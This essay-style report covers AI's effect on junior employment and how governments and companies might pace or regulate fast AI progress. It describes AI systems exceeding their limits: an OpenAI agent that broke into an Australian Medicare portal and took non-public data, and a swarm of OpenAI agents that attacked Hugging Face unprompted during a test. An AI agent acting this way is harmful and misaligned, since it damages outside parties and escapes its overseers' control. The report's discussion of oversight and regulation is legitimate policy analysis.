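Two patterns suggest that AI is contributing to the declines in employment. Employment has fallen most where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and it is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an assistant. Young workers also rely more than experienced workers on textbook knowledge, which language models have learned, and less on knowledge gained in practice.

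However, the result weakens a lot when Brynjolfsson and colleagues take education into account. They also compared employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, in a sample that goes back to 2018:

| Differences between occupations that they adjust for | Gap in growth |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
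| Interest rates, degrees and remote work together | 8 points |

The last two figures are too uncertain to rule out chance. They could mean that something else has hurt young graduates. They could also mean that AI affects young workers mainly through jobs that require degrees, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the differences began before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

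### The case for remote work

Working from home is another possible explanation. Managers may find it harder to supervise new employees over video, and new employees may learn more slowly without colleagues nearby. Both problems would make employers less willing to hire people with no experience.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied junior hiring using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When considered alone, either kind of exposure predicts a fall in juniors' share of new hires, of around five percentage points for a large difference in exposure. When both are considered together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable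 from zero.

The timing also supports them. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an essay in the newsletter Forked Lightning, points out that juniors' share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. It also suggests that remote work may have helped AI by turning junior office work into tasks machines can read. If so, both explanations could be partly right.

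Remote work explains much more in one study than in the other, which may partly be because they measure different things. Lambert and Schindler measure the share of new hires who are junior, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure how many young people an occupation employs. If a firm cuts junior and senior hiring equally, juniors' share of new hires stays the same, but the number of young employees can fall. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025. Remote work seems a better explanation for how the decline began than for why the gap was still widening in mid-2026.

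*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses government records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this in support of their findings. But Tucker also finds that hiring fell immediately, when very few firms used AI. Some employers may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, but the timing is also a reason to look for another cause.

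### Recent graduates and other new evidence

If AI had made it much harder to start a career, unemployment among new graduates should have risen. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this with US survey data for June, July and August 2026, the first summer in which they thought AI use might be widespread enough to matter. New graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but have stopped looking raises the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there is still no significant increase in 2026.

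New graduates have a hard time finding work. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) puts their unemployment rate in June at 5.7%, compared with 4.1% for all workers. But Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* finds that graduates' position relative to other workers had been worsening for years before generative AI was common at work.

Fairlie and Wu's result is consistent with the 19% shortfall. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café adds to the shortfall without raising unemployment, because she is employed. In the ADP data, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. Young people who take those jobs instead may still earn less or lose the chance to learn a profession.

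NPR also describes a study of more than 21,000 US firms in which the heaviest spenders on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after adopting it. This counts against the idea that firms buy AI mainly to replace junior staff, but growing firms can more easily afford both AI and new hires.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, especially of entry-level workers. In an experiment, some managers were asked about routine junior work and others about junior work that requires judgement. Those asked about work requiring judgement were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone, by about half a point on a five-point scale. This reluctance could weaken if AI becomes better at judgement.

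### The pace of electrification

Electrification is the usual example of how slowly a technology can change work. Esposito and Zhang date each technology from its first widely usable product, which they take to be the Niagara power line of 1896 for electricity and the language model GPT-2 of 2019 for AI. Electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara line. Seven years after GPT-2, 24% of US firms use AI, and 45% of employed adults use generative AI for their jobs.

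AI has reached people much faster than electricity did. About 40% of adults were using generative AI at home within five or six years, whereas electric service took 26 years to reach a similar share of households. The comparison with factories is less clear, because a firm counts as an AI user if it uses a chatbot for one task, while the figure for motors measures how much of the work electricity did. The share of working hours people spend using AI is a closer match, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimated it at 3.5% at most for August 2024. On that measure, AI was not obviously ahead of electricity at a similar age.

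Comparisons between AI and electricity also depend on the starting dates. Motors took 22 years from the opening of Edison's first central power station, in 1882, to supply a tenth of factory power. AI is only four years old if we count from the release of ChatGPT. Whichever dates we choose, few firms have yet reorganised their work around AI as thoroughly as factory owners eventually did for electricity. We can't tell from the early adoption figures how long that reorganisation will take.

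### What slow change does not reveal

Even if AI has already begun to replace workers, national statistics might not show it. Esposito and Zhang model an economy in which AI becomes 50% more efficient and starting a new product becomes easier. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6%, then recover in about three years. If it is spread over about seven years, hours fall by 0.23% at most. In an economy with 150 million jobs, that is equivalent to about 350,000 jobs, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs.

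In data up to early 2026, Esposito and Zhang find no clear difference in job losses or job creation between industries with more and less exposure to AI. Their model predicts this if AI spreads slowly, but a model in which AI has no effect on employment would predict it too. The result does rule out a sudden shock of the size they simulate. It is much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because they simulate a single improvement, after which firms have time to expand and hire again. If AI improved faster and faster, the next shock could come before the economy had recovered from the last.

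It is also hard to tell whether weak technology or slow organisations are holding change back. The McKinsey survey gives some evidence that slow organisations are part of the cause, since large and small companies can buy much the same agents, yet only the large ones have increased their use. The GitHub data give some evidence that weak technology is too. Autocomplete alone raised developers' releases by about 10%, while all the tools together raised them by 30%, so better tools evidently removed part of the obstacle.

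The distinction between technical and organisational limits matters because the next model could remove the technical ones. If AI could review code as reliably as the best programmers, for example, companies that already use coding agents might adopt it within weeks, but they would take longer to change who is responsible for mistakes or to redesign a department. Researchers could study which kind of limit matters more by following companies with similar working practices when a better model comes out. A sudden rise in finished work at all of them would suggest that the technology had been the main obstacle, while a rise only at those that had reorganised would suggest that the obstacle was mostly organisational.

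### Signs of an overwhelmed labour market

A labour market can lose many jobs and still cope if people find new ones quickly. Suppose a country has 100 million workers, a million of them lose their jobs each month, and a third of the unemployed find work each month. Unemployment settles at three million. If twice as many people lose their jobs each month, unemployment rises to six million, and if the unemployed also take twice as long to find work, it rises to 12 million.

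The last case is most likely when many occupations shrink at once. A bookkeeper who loses her job can often move into payroll or customer service, but not if those jobs are disappearing too. A general slump can have the same effect, so researchers would have to check that the losses were concentrated in work that AI can do. Several changes together would be much stronger evidence than the present gap among young workers:

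- **Layoffs rise in exposed jobs.** So far, the rate at which people leave or lose these jobs has fallen.
- **Experienced workers fall behind too.** They make up most of the workforce, and the ADP data show no comparable gap among them.
- **The mix of occupations changes unusually fast.** In October 2025, Money described a study which found that the change in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release looked much like the changes that followed earlier technologies.
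- **New workplaces stop making up for losses at old ones.** Between late 2022 and early 2026, US workplaces that existed before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 13.6% of total employment in 2019, after counting those that grew. New workplaces more than made up for this, and the losses were no faster than in the three years before.

New firms are especially important for rehiring. Esposito and Zhang find that between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new US firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year while existing firms lost about one million. In two studies they cite, 10% to 20% more firms started in industries where AI can help founders most, an early sign of a similar response to AI. But a founder may work alone for a year or more before hiring anyone, so job losses can appear in statistics well before the new jobs do.

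Official data can also arrive late. The workplace figures that Esposito and Zhang used in November 2026 ended in March. If AI began to replace workers rapidly in April, those figures would not show the losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now plan to update their payroll results every month (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, 2026), which could reveal a sudden change much sooner.

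## Whether governments can act in time

Payroll data can warn a government that jobs are disappearing, but officials then have to agree on a rule, write it and enforce it, and AI keeps changing in the meantime. Technology changes faster than law, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree while an army is cutting down his forest.

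### Too early or too late

Even a government that could act quickly would have trouble knowing when to act. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, when nobody could show what low doses did to the public. By the time researchers could, cars and refineries relied on it, and the United States did not finish banning it for road vehicles until 1996.

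Faster AI progress leaves governments less time to act after they can show a danger and before it becomes hard to control. Suppose officials can't show that automated research is dangerous until it makes AI progress three times as fast, and can't easily control it once progress is ten times as fast. A legislature has time to pass a law if AI takes three years to get from the first point to the second, but most legislatures don't if it takes six months.

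According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic used to ask mainly for transparency rules because the risks weren't clear enough for anything more precise. After its Mythos Preview model disrupted computer security around the world, Anthropic called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

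To get around this dilemma, Karnofsky (2024) proposes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies publish rough commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products, because research alone could take decades to produce mature methods for managing AI's risks. Many of these are "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to add a particular safeguard if a model can do some dangerous thing. This is much faster than legislation, but the same flexibility lets companies weaken their commitments.

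### The European timetable

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a comprehensive law can take. The last column of this table gives how many times METR's time horizon would have doubled since the Act was proposed, at its long-run rate of about one doubling every 196 days.

| Step | Date | Doublings since the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
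| Negotiators reach a political agreement | December 2023 | 4.9 |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 6.1 |
| Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 8.0 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 9.8 |
| Duties begin for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 12.3 |
| Duties begin for AI in regulated products | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 13.6 |

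Nearly ten doublings is about a 900-fold increase, but the comparison exaggerates how late the EU was. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Counted from that date, the delay is less than four years, or about seven doublings. Developers also had to follow the rules a year before the Commission could enforce them.

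The 196-day doubling time is an average since 2019, and the time horizon has doubled faster in recent years. However, the latest values are hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure.

More importantly, a law doesn't become obsolete each time the horizon doubles. A duty to report serious incidents applies equally well to a model that can work for ten minutes and one that can work for 16 hours. A rule that applies only above a fixed amount of training computation becomes outdated much faster, because better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation. Anthropic's June proposal would cover developers that train with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion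 a year on AI research. According to The Decoder, the company wants officials to review these limits at least once a year.

Delays continue after lawmakers vote. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses by 16 months because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. In Illinois, the first audits of AI developers are due in 2028. Clark gives a 30% chance that a model can train its own successor by the end of 2027, before those audits start.

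### A break-in that nobody noticed

Governments also can't respond to incidents they don't know about. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

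OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, following a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff found it about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

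The damage seems to have been small. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by the late notice and said investigators would also look at why government systems had missed the breach.

It took 92 days for the prime minister's office to learn of the break-in, and OpenAI told no one in government for the first 83. A reporting deadline would have removed only a small part of that delay, because most of it came before anyone had noticed the break-in. Anthropic's June proposal would give companies 15 days to report a serious security incident. If the 15 days start when a company discovers the incident, OpenAI would have had to send its email by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A rule requiring companies to monitor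 their agents as they run would have helped more. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Proposals to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

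Employees of the leading AI companies had already signed a public statement, also called Pacing the Frontier. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*.

Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Some bank supervisors already work this way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
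2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says governments would have to help, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law, for instance, restricts what rivals can agree with one another.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

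In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder says he starts with voluntary steps because "passing laws can take time". An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, described a similar range of options for companies whose models turn out to have dangerous abilities. The weakest is a voluntary pause under public pressure, and the strongest is a law requiring companies to test their models and pause if they find such abilities.

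On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law based on five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises them:

- Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
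- Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before they use a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- Companies meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The waiting period is aimed most directly at an intelligence explosion, because it lengthens what Ord calls the generation time. Suppose a company produces a new model every 60 days, and each one helps build the next. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 74 days and cut the pace by about a fifth, while a 60-day wait would halve it. If AI later shortened the cycle to ten days, even a 14-day wait would cut the pace by more than half. A 14-day wait would limit any company to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to about four. The real slowdown would be smaller, because older models could keep working on the successor during the wait.

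Several members of Congress want much more. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna answered Amodei's first essay by calling for a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic can turn off its models, now and in the future.

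In his newsletter TheZvi, Zvi Mowshowitz supports audits and risk reports, but doesn't see how to word the requirements to stop companies from meeting them on paper while ignoring their purpose. He also says that AI companies have given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Promises that companies can change

Voluntary commitments have a mixed record. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. A pause would hurt a company most in a close race, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

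Anthropic has since taken smaller steps. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. It has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei says the delay let the company move people to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

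These steps are more than symbolic, because a six-week delay is a serious disadvantage for a company in a close race. But Anthropic took them voluntarily and can reverse them. Amodei also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that he doesn't explain how Anthropic would find this out.

Events at OpenAI suggest that internal warnings aren't always enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that the company's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems.

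### The response from Washington

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay, but the US and Chinese governments did not. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump's answer to the idea of slowing down: "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

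On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under this one-page agreement, each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent committee of its board oversee this work. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

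The companies signed the accord little more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas a law would probably have taken years. But the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. It also doesn't limit the pace of progress. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line that leaves room for binding rules: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

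The signatories disagree about what the accord achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". If he is right, companies can make AI safe without slowing down. Nvidia has a commercial reason to prefer this view, since slower progress would probably reduce demand for its chips.

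In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That is quick for a government report, but at METR's long-run rate, the time horizon of the best models would grow by about half over the same period.

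Congress could act without the president's support, but only with large majorities. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. A bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, which he thinks is probably achievable for AI. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 11 senators and up to 40 representatives from outside their party.

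Public opinion is much less divided. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He expects Congress to start with measures both parties already support, such as export controls and better protection against the theft of models. Congress could also attach AI rules to a spending bill or other bill it has to pass, which would make them harder to veto.

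### What a few extra years would buy

Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that only a complete halt to AI progress would prevent an intelligence explosion. If AI will start one when it reaches a certain level of ability, halving the pace of progress only delays it, for instance from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030. Smith thinks governments could arrange a slowdown if they were frightened enough, but not a halt, because the advantage of continuing would be too great.

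Smith also expects an intelligence explosion to far outpace alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He accepts that slowing down might help this research catch up if AI progress is steady, but thinks that otherwise a superintelligent AI would end up deciding its own goals.

Smith's arithmetic is right, but "only a few years" may be a long time for people who have to prepare. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people effectively, so researchers had little to study. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

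Who is right depends largely on how long the safety work takes. Suppose an explosion would start in two years, and researchers need three years to find a reliable way to check a model's goals. Halving the pace of AI progress would give them four years, which is enough. If they need ten years, or can only learn what they need from models that don't exist yet, the delay helps much less. It also helps less if AI does most of the safety research, because slower AI progress would then slow that research too.

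Lawmakers could also use the time. Two more years would be enough for Australia to pass its planned legislation and for Illinois to begin its audits. Five years is nearly as long as the EU took to go from proposal to enforcement.

Smith's objection applies to a slowdown before an explosion starts. A waiting period between generations of AI would have its greatest effect once one has started, when AI might otherwise improve itself every few days. It could turn an explosion into a series of steps, with time to examine each new model. But every leading developer, including those in China, would have to follow the rule, and someone would have to check that they weren't secretly using new models for research.

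### What made fast action possible in 2020

Governments can act quickly in some conditions. Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine on 2 December that year, and the United States followed on 11 December, three weeks after the manufacturers applied. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps.

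Much of the preparation for Covid-19 vaccines came before the pandemic. Researchers had worked on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses for years, and US regulators already had the legal power to authorise medicines in an emergency. Governments then paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the companies overlapped trial stages that they normally run one after another. Regulators also had a clear result to judge, because in a trial of more than 40,000 people, 162 of those given a placebo fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 8 of those given the vaccine.

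Regulators have few of these advantages with AI. No US agency has clear legal power to keep a dangerous model off the market. Embedded evaluators could supply evidence as it appears, much as vaccine regulators reviewed trial data before the final application. But METR can barely measure what the best models can do, and there is no agreed test for whether a model is safe. Blocking a model would also be harder politically, because it would stop a company from selling its product, while authorising a vaccine let companies sell something most people wanted.

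The pause in Texas also shows how quickly an official can act without waiting for a new law. Legislatures could therefore save a lot of time by creating emergency powers over AI before they need them and stating clearly when officials may use them.

AI may help shorten some of the delays. An AI that monitored the Services Australia inbox could have alerted someone to OpenAI's email within minutes instead of 36 hours. AI could also help officials draft rules or read thousands of responses to a consultation. But it would have done less to shorten the EU's timetable. The EU's governments and parliament took more than two and a half years to reach a political agreement, and lawmakers chose to allow another two years of transition time for general-purpose models. Companies could also use AI to lobby faster and find loopholes.

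Because nobody knows how fast AI will progress, governments have reason to look for policies that work reasonably well at different speeds. RAND, an American research institute, developed a general method for such choices called robust decision making. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures and look for one that avoids bad results in most of them, instead of choosing the best policy for the future they think most likely.

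A permanent ban on more capable AI would do a lot of harm if progress turned out to be slow and manageable. A law that took five years to apply could be useless if an explosion came within two years. An emergency power to delay a new model would do much less harm if nobody needed it, and officials could use it quickly if they did. It would still need a trigger that outsiders could check, such as a sustained doubling in the pace of progress across several companies. Today, officials would have to rely mostly on the companies for that evidence.
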